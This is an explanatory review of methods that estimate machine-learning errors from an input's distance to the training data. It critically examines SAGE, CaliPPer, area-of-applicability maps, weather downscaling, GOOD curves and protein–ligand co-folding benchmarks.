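Filtering changes which cases count towards the result without improving the model. Suppose a model is right on 99% of 1,000 clean images and 50% of 1,000 distorted ones, or 74.5% overall. A filter that removes all the distorted images raises accuracy to 99%, although the model's answers are unchanged. With SAGE, many of the distorted digits that remained were probably mildly distorted. Digits with mild stretching became prominent only among roughly the top tenth of scores.

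The improvement does show that the score is related to errors, because removing images at random would leave accuracy about the same. Accuracy also rose when the researchers filtered the unaltered training and test images. This is stronger evidence, because the filter could not have improved accuracy there just by removing artificially distorted images.

Part of that gain may come from confidence, which is not purely a measure of similarity. A badly written 4 that could be a 9 may have hundreds of close neighbours in the training data. The companion will assign it low confidence, and ResNet18 may well misclassify it, because the digit is ambiguous rather than unfamiliar.

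Schreyer and colleagues also report that SAGE worked better as a filter for distorted digits than any of its three measures alone. But they compared the filters at equal thresholds, and the same threshold can remove different numbers of images under different measures. If a filter removes more of the hard images, the model will be more accurate on the rest. Comparing the filters at the same acceptance rate would be fairer. They also added a distortion specifically to show that confidence can be misleading, which put confidence at a disadvantage.

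SAGE is also limited by using one score for every model. If a hospital replaces its classifier with another trained on the same data, the new one may fail on different images, but each image keeps its SAGE score. *Assessing generalization of SGD via disagreement* (Jiang and Baek, 2022) describes networks trained twice on the same data with different random seeds. The two versions disagreed on new inputs about as often as each was wrong. If there are only two possible answers, each version shares only about half of its mistakes with the other, so no single score can rank both sets of mistakes perfectly.

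A developer with access to the model's internal features can measure distance in those instead. *Dimensionality Reduction and Nearest Neighbors for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) uses Mahalanobis distance this way for four networks that outline the liver in medical scans. SAGE needs the training data but not the model's internal features, so it suits a user who has a closed model and knows what it was trained on.

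For artificial distortions, the results support claim 1, that an input is unusual, and give some evidence for claim 2, that the model is more likely to be wrong on it. They do not support claim 3, which is about the error rate on a batch. The F1 of 0.90 was measured on one mix of eight distortions, and a different mix could change the score at the same threshold. The method also does not prove a limit on error, which claim 4 would require.

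### Digits that read as other digits

Flipping a handwritten 5 vertically can make it look convincingly like a 2. If a scanner flipped the page this way, a model that answers "2" is wrong, because the writer meant 5. Yet the image may lie close to many training examples of 2, be reconstructed accurately and get a confident answer. Schreyer and colleagues call such images imposters and acknowledge that SAGE cannot identify them.

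The SAGE paper removed the imposters from its main analysis, describing them as a small minority. Mirroring all the 2s and 5s among the 8,000 test digits in both directions gives 3,200 images, or 5% of the 64,000 distorted digits. The captions still give the full 64,000, so it is unclear which results leave the imposters out. Removing the imposters makes the score look better than it is, because they are the errors it is least able to detect.

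The researchers expect imposters to be rare in practice because real images are more complex, and they saw none among the distorted CIFAR-10 photographs. That result is weak evidence, because none of their distortions would turn a horse into a ship, however complex the photographs were. The CIFAR-10 classes are also hard to confuse, since "automobile" contains only cars and "truck" only tractor-trailers. In datasets with less distinct classes, two things that need different answers can look very similar without any mirroring, as a cancer and a harmless mole sometimes do.

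### A test on skin lesions

In the doctoral dissertation *Enhancing Generalization of Machine Learning Models for Oncology Informatics*, Schreyer (2025) acknowledges that the first tests included no natural shifts and no comparison with the best existing methods, then tests SAGE on real differences between clinics. The companion was trained on 9,013 images from HAM10000, a collection of skin lesions photographed in Australia and Austria through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin. The foreign images came from Argentina, Brazil and the United States. The separate model was an existing classifier, also trained on HAM10000, that predicts whether a lesion is malignant.

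The median score was 0.50 for home test images and 0.06 for the American ones. The Brazilian images, from the PAD-UFES-20 collection, also scored lower than the home images. In Tran's audit, PAD-UFES-20 images had looked more familiar than the home images, but the networks in that audit had been trained to hide each image's source.

Schreyer labelled the foreign images by hand to see what lowered their scores. Images with a ruler scored about half as high as the baseline. Scores fell by 39% for patients with the lightest skin and 75% for those with the darkest, possibly because the ruler stands out more against dark skin. When Schreyer removed images with rulers, dense hair, visible background and similar problems, most of the difference between skin types disappeared. If clinics photograph lesions beside a ruler, a user who filters by score would therefore tend to reject more images of dark-skinned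 patients.

Schreyer then combined 500 images from each of the four collections and filtered them at a threshold of 0.2. The classifier's AUROC for telling malignant from benign lesions rose from 0.82 to 0.95. But the filter kept 87.2% of the home images and only 8.4% of the American ones, so home images made up a much larger share of the filtered set. The classifier may also have been trained on some of those home images, because it was ready-made and Schreyer split HAM10000 into training and test images independently of its original training.

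This does not explain the whole gain, because filtering also improved AUROC among smartphone photographs, which HAM10000 does not contain. At least on those images, the score was related to error across a natural shift, which is better evidence for claim 2 than the results on artificial distortions.

The results were much worse for four cancers missing from HAM10000, including squamous cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. Images of these cancers tended to get low scores, as they should. But among the images that passed the 0.2 threshold, the classifier's accuracy on these cancers was 3.6% lower than before filtering, while its accuracy on the two cancers in HAM10000 was 19.6% higher.

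Schreyer also counted the cancers that the classifier had called benign. For the four new kinds, an average of 88% of these mistakes scored below 0.151, a cut-off that keeps 90% of the training images. The other 12% looked similar enough to the training images to pass, and these were real, unaltered photographs. The 88% is hard to judge without knowing how many correctly identified cancers the same cut-off would reject.

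## Turning distance into an estimate of error

Schreyer and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.90 after filtering, but only on one mix of distorted digits. To estimate performance on a different mix (claim 3), a developer needs to know how error changes with distance and how far the new inputs lie from the training data. Finding how error changes with distance requires labels, but measuring the distances of the new inputs does not.

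### Bands and weights

The developer collects calibration data that span the distances expected in deployment, sorts them into bands by distance, and measures accuracy in each band. The next step is to find what share of the new inputs falls in each band, and to average the accuracies with those shares as weights:

estimated accuracy = Σ w_b a_b

where a_b is the accuracy in band b on the calibration data and w_b is the share of new inputs in that band. Here is the calculation for two batches given to the same model:

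| Band | Accuracy on calibration data | Share of batch A | Share of batch B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 95% | 60% | 20% |
| Middle | 85% | 30% | 30% |
| Far | 55% | 10% | 50% |
| **Estimated accuracy** | | **88%** | **72%** |

For batch A, the three bands contribute 57, 25.5 and 5.5 percentage points. For batch B, they contribute 19, 25.5 and 27.5.

Far examples are usually scarce, so accuracy in the far band tends to be the least certain. If the 55% came from 40 examples, its standard error is about 8 percentage points. That adds 0.8 points of standard error to the estimate for batch A and 4 points to the one for batch B. Extra labels therefore help most in bands that have few calibration examples but are common in deployment.

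A developer can also fit a curve through the bands, which smooths out some of the noise. Beyond the farthest calibration example, though, there is no calibration data to check the curve against, so the estimate depends on the shape the developer chose. If the three bands are at distances 1, 2 and 3, then at distance 4 a straight line fitted to them gives an accuracy of 38%, a parabola gives 5%, and a curve that levels off after the last band gives 55%.

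### When accuracy within a band changes

The weighted average is exact if accuracy in each band is the same on the new batch as on the calibration data. The calculation does not test this assumption. If accuracy in the far band falls to 35%, the true accuracy on batch B is 62%, but the estimate is still 72%. In general, the true accuracy minus the estimate is Σ w_b (a′_b − a_b), where a′_b is the accuracy in band b on the new batch.

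A changed labelling rule can cause this at any distance, but it can also happen when the correct answers stay the same. Suppose half the far calibration images are cartoons, which the model gets right 80% of the time, and half are night photographs, which it gets right 30% of the time. The average is the 55%. If all the far images in batch B are night photographs, the true accuracy on the batch is 59.5%. Narrower bands would not help if cartoons and night photographs are equally far from the training data.

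The weighted average is not exact for AUROC, even when the model performs as before in every band, because a pooled AUROC also compares cases from different bands.

### CaliPPer and ten binding models

Researchers have to test for each task whether distance predicts error well enough to be useful. In a detailed example from immunology, Zheng, Lou and colleagues (2026) built CaliPPer, which estimates how well a binding model will perform on a new dataset. Binding models predict whether an immune receptor will attach to a target, which helps laboratories choose candidates for testing. Five of the ten models in the study predict whether a T-cell receptor binds an epitope, a short piece of protein, and the other five predict whether an antibody binds a variant of a viral protein. The T-cell data contained 40,516 examples with 783 epitopes, and the antibody data covered 80 variants from SARS-CoV-2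 and influenza.

An earlier benchmark of 50 T-cell models gave reason to doubt that distance could be used to estimate error here. According to Zheng and colleagues, the correlation between average edit distance and performance was below 0.1 in absolute value. Edit distance is the number of letters that must change to turn one sequence into another.

CaliPPer combines three sequences for each example. For T cells, these are the epitope and one segment from each of the receptor's two chains. For antibodies, they are the heavy chain, the light chain and the viral variant. To compare a new example with a training example, CaliPPer computes a distance for each sequence and rescales it by the mean and spread of such distances in the training data. It then weights the three distances and keeps only the largest. The final distance is the average over the 50 nearest training examples for T cells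 and the 30 nearest for antibodies.

The weight of sequence type i is

w_i = σ_i C_i / Σ σ_j C_j, with C_i = Σ P_i(s)²

where σ_i measures how much the distances vary and P_i(s) is the share of training examples that have sequence s. C_i is the chance that two randomly drawn training examples have the same sequence. If the data contain ten equally common epitopes, C is 0.1 for the epitope. If they contain 10,000 receptors that are all different, C is 0.0001 for the receptor. The epitope then gets most of the weight, so a new epitope gives a large distance even when the receptor looks familiar.

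The researchers sorted test examples into four to eight bands and correlated each band's mean distance with the model's performance on that band. They used cross-validation, which divides the data into parts called folds and tests a model on each fold after training it on the others. With average precision as the measure, performance fell with distance for all ten models, and the correlations ranged from 0.80 to 0.92 in size. These correlations are between band averages, which hide most of the variation between individual examples, so they do not show that distance can be used to identify which individual predictions are wrong.

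Average precision also depends on how many of the examples are true binders, so it can fall with distance simply because binders become rarer. AUROC does not depend on that proportion, but its correlations with distance averaged only 0.28 to 0.58 for the antibody models. Zheng and colleagues explain that AUROC hardly varied between folds for these models, which left little variation for distance to correlate with.

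For the T-cell models, the mean correlation was 0.87 with the combined distance and 0.43 with a distance based on a single receptor chain. Zheng and colleagues attribute the difference to the weighting of the chains. However, the single-chain distance also left out the epitope, and because none of the epitopes in each test fold appeared in training, it could not measure the main difference between the test and training data. It also averaged over all training examples rather than the nearest ones, and omitted the rescaling. The comparison shows that the choice of features matters a great deal, but not how much of the gain came from the weights.

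To turn distance into an estimate, CaliPPer fits a curve to labelled bands:

performance = a e^(−bd) + c + βp̄

where d is the band's mean distance, p̄ is the model's mean predicted probability in the band, and a, b, c and β are fitted constants. The βp̄ term allows for datasets that differ in their share of binders or in how high the model's probabilities run. The basic version then weights the bands by the number of new examples in each, as in the procedure above. The main version starts from importance weighting and uses a distance curve to correct the error that remains.

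| Test | Source of the calibration labels | Mean absolute error | Correlation of estimated and measured performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-cell, cross-validation | other folds | 0.008 | 0.998 |
| T-cell, separate test sets | other test sets | 0.036 | 0.956 |
| Antibody, cross-validation | other folds | 0.017 | 0.964 |
| Antibody, separate test sets | one fold of the original data | 0.070 | 0.407 |

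The estimates are off by 0.036 on average, which is accurate enough to help choose between models or decide whether to run an experiment. The near-perfect correlations are less informative because each pools AUROC, average precision and F1. These measures can have quite different typical values, so estimates that matched only each measure's typical value could still correlate strongly with the measured values.

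Zheng and colleagues attribute the correlation of 0.407 to the narrow range of performance on the three antibody test sets, where AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.09, compared with 0.20 for the T-cell sets. A narrow range lowers a correlation when the errors stay the same size. It also makes the error of 0.070 less impressive, because always guessing the average would give a mean error of about 0.07 if the values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.09. This comparison is rough, since the 0.070 also includes average precision and nobody would know the average beforehand.

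The calibration data may be another reason. For each T-cell test set, the researchers fitted the relation on the other test sets, so the calibration labels already covered several shifts. For the antibody test sets, they fitted it on one fold of the original data. The antibody setup gave the worst result in the table, and it is closer to the situation of a developer who has labels only from familiar sources.

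The researchers also left out one group of T-cell data, taken from an external database and covering pathogens other than SARS-CoV-2. The model did little better than guessing on this group, with an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.54, so there was no decline in performance with distance to fit. They point out that labelled calibration data of this kind would reveal the problem, but a user without such labels would have no warning.

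Adding distance to importance weighting improved the estimates more on some data than on others. On T-cell data split by distance, measured AUROC values spanned 0.37, but estimates from importance weighting alone spanned only 0.13. The distance correction removed much of that error. On five published studies, the correction lowered the mean error only from 0.033 to 0.031 for AUROC, and from 0.105 to 0.087 for average precision. Estimates were also less accurate for single epitopes than for whole datasets. For one T-cell model, they were off by 0.088 on average across 35 epitopes.

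CaliPPer can also adjust individual predictions. It estimates how often the model's "binds" and "does not bind" answers are right at each distance. Where those answers are unreliable, it moves predictions towards the overall share of binders. When the model ranked 100 possible cancer targets from five patients, none of its top five had been confirmed by laboratory tests. After the adjustment, three of the new top five were confirmed targets. The change is striking but rests on very few cases. On the separate test sets, AUROC rose for 22 of 30 combinations of model and dataset.

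### The area of applicability

Environmental scientists often train a model on measurements from field sites and use it to map a whole region. Much of the map may have a climate, soil or terrain that no site had. In *Predicting into unknown space?* (2021), Hanna Meyer and Edzer Pebesma proposed marking the "area of applicability", the part of the map where the model's cross-validated error can be expected to hold.

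They first compute a dissimilarity index for each place on the map:

DI(x) = minᵢ ‖x − xᵢ‖ / d̄

where the numerator is the distance to the nearest training site and d̄ is the mean distance between all pairs of training sites. The features are standardised and then multiplied by their importance in the trained model, so a feature that the model relies on counts for more. The formula resembles the one in PhysicsAI, but a mean distance is much less sensitive to one odd training example than the largest distance is.

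The threshold comes from cross-validation. The method recomputes the index for each training site, using only sites in other folds. It then discards outliers, which are values more than 1.5 times the interquartile range above the upper quartile, and takes the largest remaining value as the threshold. If the lower and upper quartiles are 0.10 and 0.20, values above 0.35 are outliers. If the largest remaining value is 0.33, that is the threshold, so a place with an index of 0.25 is inside the area and one with 0.5 is outside.

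The reasoning is that cross-validation has tested the model on sites up to this far from its training data, so the measured error should apply to places no farther away. This is the band method with a single band and no error estimate beyond it. In simulations by Meyer and Pebesma, error inside the area was close to the cross-validated error, but the cross-validated error no longer applied outside it. They also fitted a relation between the index and error, so users could map expected performance or choose a stricter limit.

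A weakness of the index is that a single nearby training site can make a place count as familiar. A later refinement from Meyer's group counts how many training sites lie within the threshold distance. Another, nearest-neighbour distance matching (Milà and colleagues, 2022), matches calibration distances to deployment distances by choosing cross-validation splits in which held-out sites lie about as far from the remaining sites as the mapped places do from the full training set.

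The result also depends on how the developer forms the folds. Field sites are often clustered, so random folds put close neighbours on both sides of the split, which gives a low threshold and a low estimated error. Folds made of whole regions give a higher threshold, and so a larger area of applicability, but usually a higher estimated error too. The area is therefore hard to interpret without the estimated error, and a larger area does not imply a better model.

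Wadoux and colleagues (2021) objected to region-based folds more generally. They argued that such folds can make a map look less accurate than it is, and that accuracy should be measured with a random sample of the mapped region. Where that is practical, it is clearly better than any distance measure. The importance weights are also risky, because a feature that made no difference among the training sites gets almost no weight, even if it matters a lot elsewhere.

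### Predicting error on unseen months

*Less is more* (Marey, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a study of extreme heat, used distance to decide which months to simulate for training data. The study trained a network to turn weather data on a 32 km grid into maps on a 1 km grid, a task known as downscaling. The choice of months mattered because simulating each one took five days on a supercomputer with 480 processor cores.

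They trained 24 versions of the network on one to eight months of weather around Montreal and Ottawa. They then tested 23 of them on months that each had not seen, which gave 112 pairs of model and month. Distance was measured in two features, mean temperature and mean relative humidity:

d = √[((T − μ_T)/σ_T)² + ((H − μ_H)/σ_H)²]

where T and H are the test month's averages, and μ and σ are the means and standard deviations of the training data. The line that best fitted the temperature errors was

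RMSE = 0.83 + 2.95d

in kelvins, which are the same size as degrees Celsius. RMSE is the root-mean-square error, a typical error size that gives extra weight to large misses.

Distance explained 90% of the variation in this error, and the number of training months explained only 7%. Adding a second July to a model trained on one July barely changed its error on a January, from 26.7 K to 26.6 K. Adding two Mays to the two Julys reduced it to 14.3 K.

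The 112 pairs covered only eight different months, so they are far from independent. Marey and colleagues therefore removed one whole month at a time, refitted the line and predicted the errors for that month. The out-of-sample R², the share of variation explained on months left out of the fit, was 0.89. In an earlier pilot with 45 pairs, they had used the same test to compare seven distances:

| Distance from the training data | Out-of-sample R² |
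|---|---|
| Distance beyond the edge, 90th percentile of the test month | 0.938 |
| Distance beyond the edge, mean of the test month | 0.934 |
| Distance to the centre | 0.902 |
| Mean distance to the two nearest examples | 0.892 |
| Distance to the nearest example | 0.887 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.731 |
| Share of the test month outside the edge | 0.657 |

Mahalanobis distance came second to last in Marey and colleagues' figures, ahead of the share outside the edge, although they call it the worst. One of the numbers may be a misprint. They blame its poor result on the relation between temperature and humidity, which changes direction between months and makes the shared covariance matrix unstable. They kept the distance to the centre, although two other measures scored higher, because those two implied an implausible error at zero distance and the centre is easy to compute from monthly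 averages.

An R² of 0.9 can hide misses that matter to a user. Marey and colleagues give three cases that can be checked against the line:

| Distance d | Error from the line | Measured error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 1.2 K | 2.8 K |
| 4.7 | 14.7 K | 13.0 K |
| 11.0 | 33.3 K | 29.1 K |

A miss of 1.6 K barely affects R² when errors reach almost 30 K, but it is large at the short distances where the network is worth using. Simple interpolation of the coarse data beats the network once d exceeds about 0.8, and below that the line predicts errors between about 0.8 and 3.2 K. The study's 90% prediction intervals also contained only 78% of the measured errors for the January cases far from the training data, and the worst miss was 8 K.

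The right distance also depends on the output, as Goodman would have expected. The distance that predicted the network's temperature errors had an R² of 0.07 for its humidity errors, and 0.38 and 0.22 for its errors in the two wind directions. Adding a second distance based on wind raised the out-of-sample R² for east–west wind from 0.09 to 0.63, but neither distance predicted the humidity errors.

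The relation did not hold when the model was used in another region, even for temperature. During the heat wave of June 2021, Vancouver was at a distance of 0.33 and Calgary at 1.75, yet mean absolute errors at weather stations were 5.30 K and 5.35 K. The line gives an error of 1.8 K for Vancouver. It was fitted to errors against simulations rather than station readings, but that is unlikely to explain the gap, because the station error in Montreal was only 1.77 K. Vancouver has mountains and types of land cover that the training region lacked, and the distance doesn't account for them because it is based on temperature and humidity.

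The relation also failed as a guide to improving a trained model. Marey and colleagues compared four ways of choosing a few dozen extra training samples. Choosing those that brought the training centre closest to the target gave the worst overall error. So few samples can shift the centre of a large training set only if they are extreme, so this rule picked samples of unusual weather. Selecting data to reduce the distance therefore may not reduce the error.

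### Making near and far test sets from one dataset

A developer may not have labelled data at a useful range of distances. In *A New Framework for Evaluating Model Out-of-Distribution Generalisation for the Biochemical Domain*, Fernández-Díaz, Hoang and colleagues (2025) create that range by splitting a single dataset at several similarity thresholds. For each threshold, they divide the data so that no test molecule's similarity to any training molecule exceeds the threshold, then train a model on one part and test it on the other. They call the plot of performance against threshold a GOOD curve.

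The method splits the data by linking every pair of molecules whose similarity exceeds the threshold. Molecules connected by any chain of links stay on the same side of the split, and the smallest groups go into the test set first. For a new collection, the method finds each molecule's highest similarity to the training data and uses a histogram of these values to weight the points on the curve. The weighted average, AU-GOOD, can be recalculated for another collection without further training.

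The weights can change which model looks best. On a dataset about whether molecules cause mutations, a nearest-neighbour model did worse than others at low similarity but still came second of four overall, because most molecules in the target collection, a library of known drugs, were similar to the training data.

The curve differs from the bands described earlier in two ways. First, each point comes from a newly trained model, so the curve describes the training method more than the deployed model. Second, a test set made at a threshold of 0.8 contains molecules with similarities anywhere up to 0.8, many of them much lower. If performance rises with similarity, the point at 0.8 will underestimate performance on molecules with similarities close to 0.8.

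Fernández-Díaz and colleagues also check that the relation exists before they use it, by computing the rank correlation between threshold and performance, which is 1 if performance always rises with similarity. They choose a similarity measure for each dataset partly on that basis. With the chosen measures, the correlation was 0.94 for acute toxicity and 0.82 for mutations, but only 0.46 for how long drugs stay in the body. It was 0.13 for a dataset on whether molecules pass through an artificial membrane, and they dropped that dataset from the model comparison. The dataset was small and unbalanced, with 1,739 positive and 295 negative cases.

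Dropping it was sensible, and many users of similarity scores never run such a check. However, if a developer tries many measures and keeps the one with the smoothest curve, some of the smoothness will be luck. The same caution applies to *Wireless Dataset Similarity* (Morais, Alikhani and colleagues, 2026), which judges distances between whole datasets by how well they predict the performance of a model trained on one dataset and tested on another. Its best distances had correlations above 0.85 on a signal-compression task. A fair test would apply the chosen distance to datasets that were not used to choose it.

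Fernández-Díaz and colleagues acknowledge that they did no follow-up experiments to confirm their estimates. The AU-GOOD values for the drug library are therefore reasoned forecasts of performance that nobody has yet compared with the models' actual errors there.

### Carrying the relation to a new shift

The fitted relation is most trustworthy when the new data differ from the training data in the same way as the calibration data did, and by no more. A line fitted on data from some months around Montreal worked for other months there but not for Vancouver, even though Vancouver was well within the range of distances the calibration data covered. The relation is also specific to one model and one output, so a developer who retrains the model should fit it again.

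A developer can test whether the relation between distance and error carries over to a new shift by leaving out one whole shift at a time, such as a month, a hospital or a laboratory, and predicting the error on it from the others. Leaving out random examples is much too easy a test, because other examples of the same shift remain in the fit. The number of shifts matters more than the number of examples. Eight months or six test sets can show that a relation often carries over, but they are too few to give much idea of how often it will fail badly.

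When the new data come from a kind of source missing from the calibration data, some labels from that source are needed, but a small number can reveal a large failure. Suppose the curve predicts 55% accuracy in the far band, and somebody labels 30 randomly chosen far inputs from the new source. If the model gets only 9 right, the prediction is almost certainly too high, since a model with 55% accuracy would do that badly less than 1% of the time. If it gets 16 right, accuracy could still be anywhere from about 35% to 70%.

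## Checking the score against controls and rival signals

In most of the examples so far, error rose with distance from the training data, as in CaliPPer's bands for binding models. But the far cases may be harder for any method, whatever it was trained on. A blurred photograph, for example, is far from a set of sharp ones, and people misread it too. The rise in error therefore doesn't establish that the models failed because the new data were unfamiliar.

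The cause may not matter to a developer who only wants to predict errors, as long as the relation between distance and errors holds. But it matters a lot for deciding what to do next, because training on similar examples should reduce the errors if unfamiliarity causes them, while the extra data may be wasted if the cases are simply hard. Distance may also predict errors less well than another signal that takes no more compute.

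One way to separate difficulty from unfamiliarity is to run a control, a method that cannot benefit from familiarity, on the same near and far cases. Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 90% near the training data to 60% far from it, while the control's falls from 70% to 55%. The control's fall suggests that difficulty explains 15 points of the model's 30-point fall, and unfamiliarity might explain the other 15. This subtraction assumes that difficulty lowers both methods' accuracy by the same number of points, so it misleads if the control does little better than guessing even on near cases and its accuracy can't fall much further.

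### Predicting how a molecule sits in a protein

Drug discovery offers unusually good data for such comparisons. Most drugs are small molecules that bind to a protein, often in a pocket on its surface. Drug designers want to know the molecule's pose (its position and shape in the pocket) because the pose suggests which parts of the molecule to change. Measuring a pose takes laboratory work, usually X-ray crystallography. Co-folding models such as AlphaFold3 and Boltz-2 instead predict the protein's structure and the pose together, from the protein's sequence and the molecule's chemical structure. They were trained mainly on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of measured structures.

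Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, tested four of these models on Runs N' Poses, a benchmark of 2,600 complexes released after the models' training data ended in September 2021. Each complex is a protein with at least one bound molecule. A prediction succeeds if the molecule's atoms are typically within 2 ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre) of their measured positions and the contacts with the protein are mostly right.

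The similarity measure multiplies how much of the pocket a training complex shares with the new one by how well the two molecules' poses overlap in volume and chemical features. With 90% of the pocket shared and an overlap of 0.5, the similarity is 45%. A complex with a familiar pocket therefore scores low if its molecule sits there in an unfamiliar pose.

All four models did better on complexes that resembled their training data. According to IPT Online's trade article *Co-Folding Models*, success fell almost linearly as similarity decreased, to about 20% for the most novel poses. The trend remained when Škrinjar and colleagues kept only one complex from each cluster of similar ones, so a few heavily studied proteins did not cause it. It also held across pocket sizes. Finding the right pocket did not seem to be the main difficulty, even for unfamiliar complexes.

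The measure still did not account for how often similar molecules appeared in the training data in other pockets. Most successes at low similarity involved molecules with more than 100 close relatives in the training data, such as the cofactors that many different proteins use. Similarity was also unrelated to whether successful poses were physically plausible. About 67% of them passed a set of plausibility checks in the less similar half of the scale and 72% in the more similar half, a difference within the margin of error.

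Boltz-2 is a useful comparison because its training data ran to June 2023 and included more than 25,000 extra entries from the archive. The extra data brought more of the test complexes close to the training set, but Škrinjar and colleagues found no sign that it helped with complexes that were still far from it. Comparing models with different training data on the same complexes is a good way to control for difficulty. This comparison is imperfect because Boltz-2 differs from its predecessor in more than its data.

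### Are unfamiliar proteins harder for every method?

*MIRAGE* (Yazdani-Jahromi, Padhi and Garibay, 2026) uses explicit controls. It measures a protein's familiarity by counting the known structures in its family, a group of proteins with broadly similar sequences. The counts come from PDBbind, a database of complexes with measured binding strengths, and cover structures up to 2019.

For poses, the control was smina, a conventional docking program that scores candidate poses with a fixed formula and learned nothing from the tested families during the experiment. The researchers ran it on 50 complexes from families with a single known structure and 50 from families with more than 300:

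| Program | Success in families with 1 structure | Success in families with more than 300 |
|---|---|---|
| smina (control) | 62% | 86% |
| SigmaDock | 52% | 80% |
| DiffDock-L | 18% | 54% |
| Boltz-2, protein sequence only | 2% | 66% |
| Boltz-2, with evolutionary data | 46% | 66% |

The control, smina, also did much worse on the unfamiliar families, so some of the learned programs' drop probably comes from harder complexes. SigmaDock and DiffDock-L are neural networks that, like smina, are given the protein's measured structure and only have to place the molecule. SigmaDock's drop was about 5 points larger than smina's. DiffDock-L fell from 54% to 18%, a drop about 13 points larger than smina's. Either difference could be chance, because with 50 complexes in each group the standard error is about 12 points if the programs' mistakes are independent. Without the control, a developer would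 probably attribute all of DiffDock-L's drop to unfamiliarity.

Boltz-2 also has to predict the protein's structure, so it cannot be compared with smina in this way, but its two rows can be compared with each other. The evolutionary data are a multiple sequence alignment, which lines up the sequences of related proteins and shows which positions tend to change together. Adding the alignment turned 22 of the 49 failures in the unfamiliar families into successes and no successes into failures. The overall success rate in the familiar families did not change.

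Much of the failure on unfamiliar families therefore came from a missing input, which could be supplied without retraining the model. Success was 2% without the alignment and 46% with it, although family size was the same in both runs. A curve relating distance to error would have been useless for runs with the alignment if it had been fitted to runs without it. The effect may not be general. With the alignment, Chai-1, another co-folding model, improved from 22% to 33% on unfamiliar families but fell from 58% to 46% on familiar ones, and many of its runs produced no pose.

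### Binding strength and a reversed ranking

Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues also tested predictions of affinity, or how strongly a molecule binds, using the correlation between predicted and measured values. Large families have a wider spread of measured values, which by itself raises the correlation. To avoid mistaking this effect for better predictions, they compared only complexes with affinities in one fixed range.

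The main control was a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. Its inputs were the molecule's chemical features and the protein's overall composition, and it always made predictions for families left out of its training data. If large families were easier for every method, the random forest's correlation should also have risen with family size.

| Known structures in the family | Nesso-1 | Boltz-2 | Random forest that never saw the family |
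|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.105 | −0.030 | 0.259 |
| 2–5 | 0.225 | −0.007 | 0.264 |
| 6–20 | 0.378 | −0.008 | 0.257 |
| 21–80 | 0.421 | 0.420 | 0.254 |
| 81–300 | 0.437 | 0.371 | 0.196 |
| More than 300 | 0.551 | 0.585 | 0.177 |

For Nesso-1, a co-folding model built to predict affinity, the gap between the largest and smallest families was +0.446, compared with −0.082 for the forest. The difference of 0.528 has a 95% interval of 0.26 to 0.75, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Boltz-2's figures are less certain because the researchers ran out of computing time and tested it on far fewer complexes.

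The forest does not use three-dimensional structure, so large families could still be easier only for methods that do. The smina results are some evidence against this, because smina uses structure and its gap on the same complexes was +0.130, well below Nesso-1's. After the researchers adjusted for molecular similarity, protein length, publication year, measurement type and other factors, Nesso-1's error still fell by 0.13 for every tenfold increase in family size, on a scale where 1 is a tenfold difference in binding strength.

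Large families often contain the same protein many times with different molecules, and these repeats could explain the gap without any wider effect of the family. When the researchers kept only proteins whose exact sequence appeared once in their data, the gap was +0.49. All the complexes in the group with more than 300 structures per family come from seven families, but leaving out any one of them changed the gap by no more than 0.015.

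The ranking of the models depended on which families they were tested on. Nesso-1 had the higher correlation over all complexes (0.588, against 0.479 for the forest), but the forest had the higher correlation on families with at most five structures (0.411, against 0.324 for Nesso-1). These figures are higher than those in the table because they cover the full range of affinities. The forest's lead on the small families is only just distinguishable from zero, with an interval of 0.007 to 0.167, and the forest may have benefited from training on other families in the same database. Even so, a laboratory that chose Nesso-1 for its overall score and then used it on a new kind of protein would have done no better than with a simple forest.

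*Molecular docking versus co-folding for protein–peptide pose prediction* found a similar change for peptides, which are short protein chains. Boltz-2 was the most accurate of three co-folding models on complexes that overlapped with its training data. Without the overlap, the accuracy of all three fell to similar levels, with Boltz-2 slightly below the others.

Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues caution that family size is a proxy for how much related data a model was trained on, because companies don't disclose all their training data. Family size also reflects how popular a protein is with researchers, how easily it forms crystals and how much chemists have invested in it. The study shows that Nesso-1's performance depends on something that correlates with family size and has little effect on the controls. It cannot distinguish memorisation from a difficulty that also correlates with family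 size but affects co-folding models in particular.

The simplest control may be a single property of the input, such as a molecule's weight. In a test on 643 molecules measured against one viral protein with little earlier structural data, ranking the molecules by weight alone gave a rank correlation with binding strength of 0.469. Nesso-1 reached 0.486 and Boltz-2 reached 0.395. One protein is too few to judge the models, but without the weight baseline, 0.486 would look like evidence that Nesso-1 works on new targets.

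### Agreement between repeated predictions

Co-folding models start from random noise, so running one several times on the same input gives several poses. In *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding*, Broster, Popovic and colleagues (2026) asked whether agreement among these poses shows that they are right. They tested seven models on the complexes from Runs N' Poses, with 25 poses per complex.

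Their CORE score measures how closely other poses reproduce each pose:

S = 1 − (1/3N) Σᵢ Σₘ min(δᵢₘ, T)/T

where N is the number of poses, δᵢₘ is the distance from pose i to its m-th closest other pose, m runs from 1 to 3, and T is 2 Å. If every pose has its three closest neighbours 0.4 Å away, the score is 1 − 0.4/2 = 0.8. If that is true of only half the poses and the others have no neighbour within 2 Å, the score is 0.4.

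To compare signals, Broster and colleagues computed how well each one separated complexes on which the model's top-ranked pose was right from those on which it was wrong. The figures are averages over the seven models:

| Signal | AUROC | Available before the experiment? |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among poses (CORE) | 0.866 | yes |
| Smallest distance between any two poses | 0.850 | yes |
| Similarity of pocket and pose to training data | 0.771 | no |
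| Model's confidence in the interface | 0.757 | yes |
| Model's overall confidence | 0.714 | yes |
| Chemical similarity of the molecule to training data | 0.689 | yes |
| Similarity of the protein's sequence to training data | 0.580 | yes |

The best similarity measure, from Runs N' Poses, requires the molecule's measured pose, which is what the model is supposed to predict. It is therefore useful for studying why models fail, but it cannot help anyone decide whether to trust a new prediction. The best measure that a user could compute in advance reached only 0.689.

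Sequence similarity probably did so badly at separating good predictions from bad because most of the proteins closely resembled ones in the training data. Škrinjar and colleagues found that even complexes with a pocket-and-pose similarity of 30 to 40% shared more than 60% of their protein sequence, on average, with the closest training complex.

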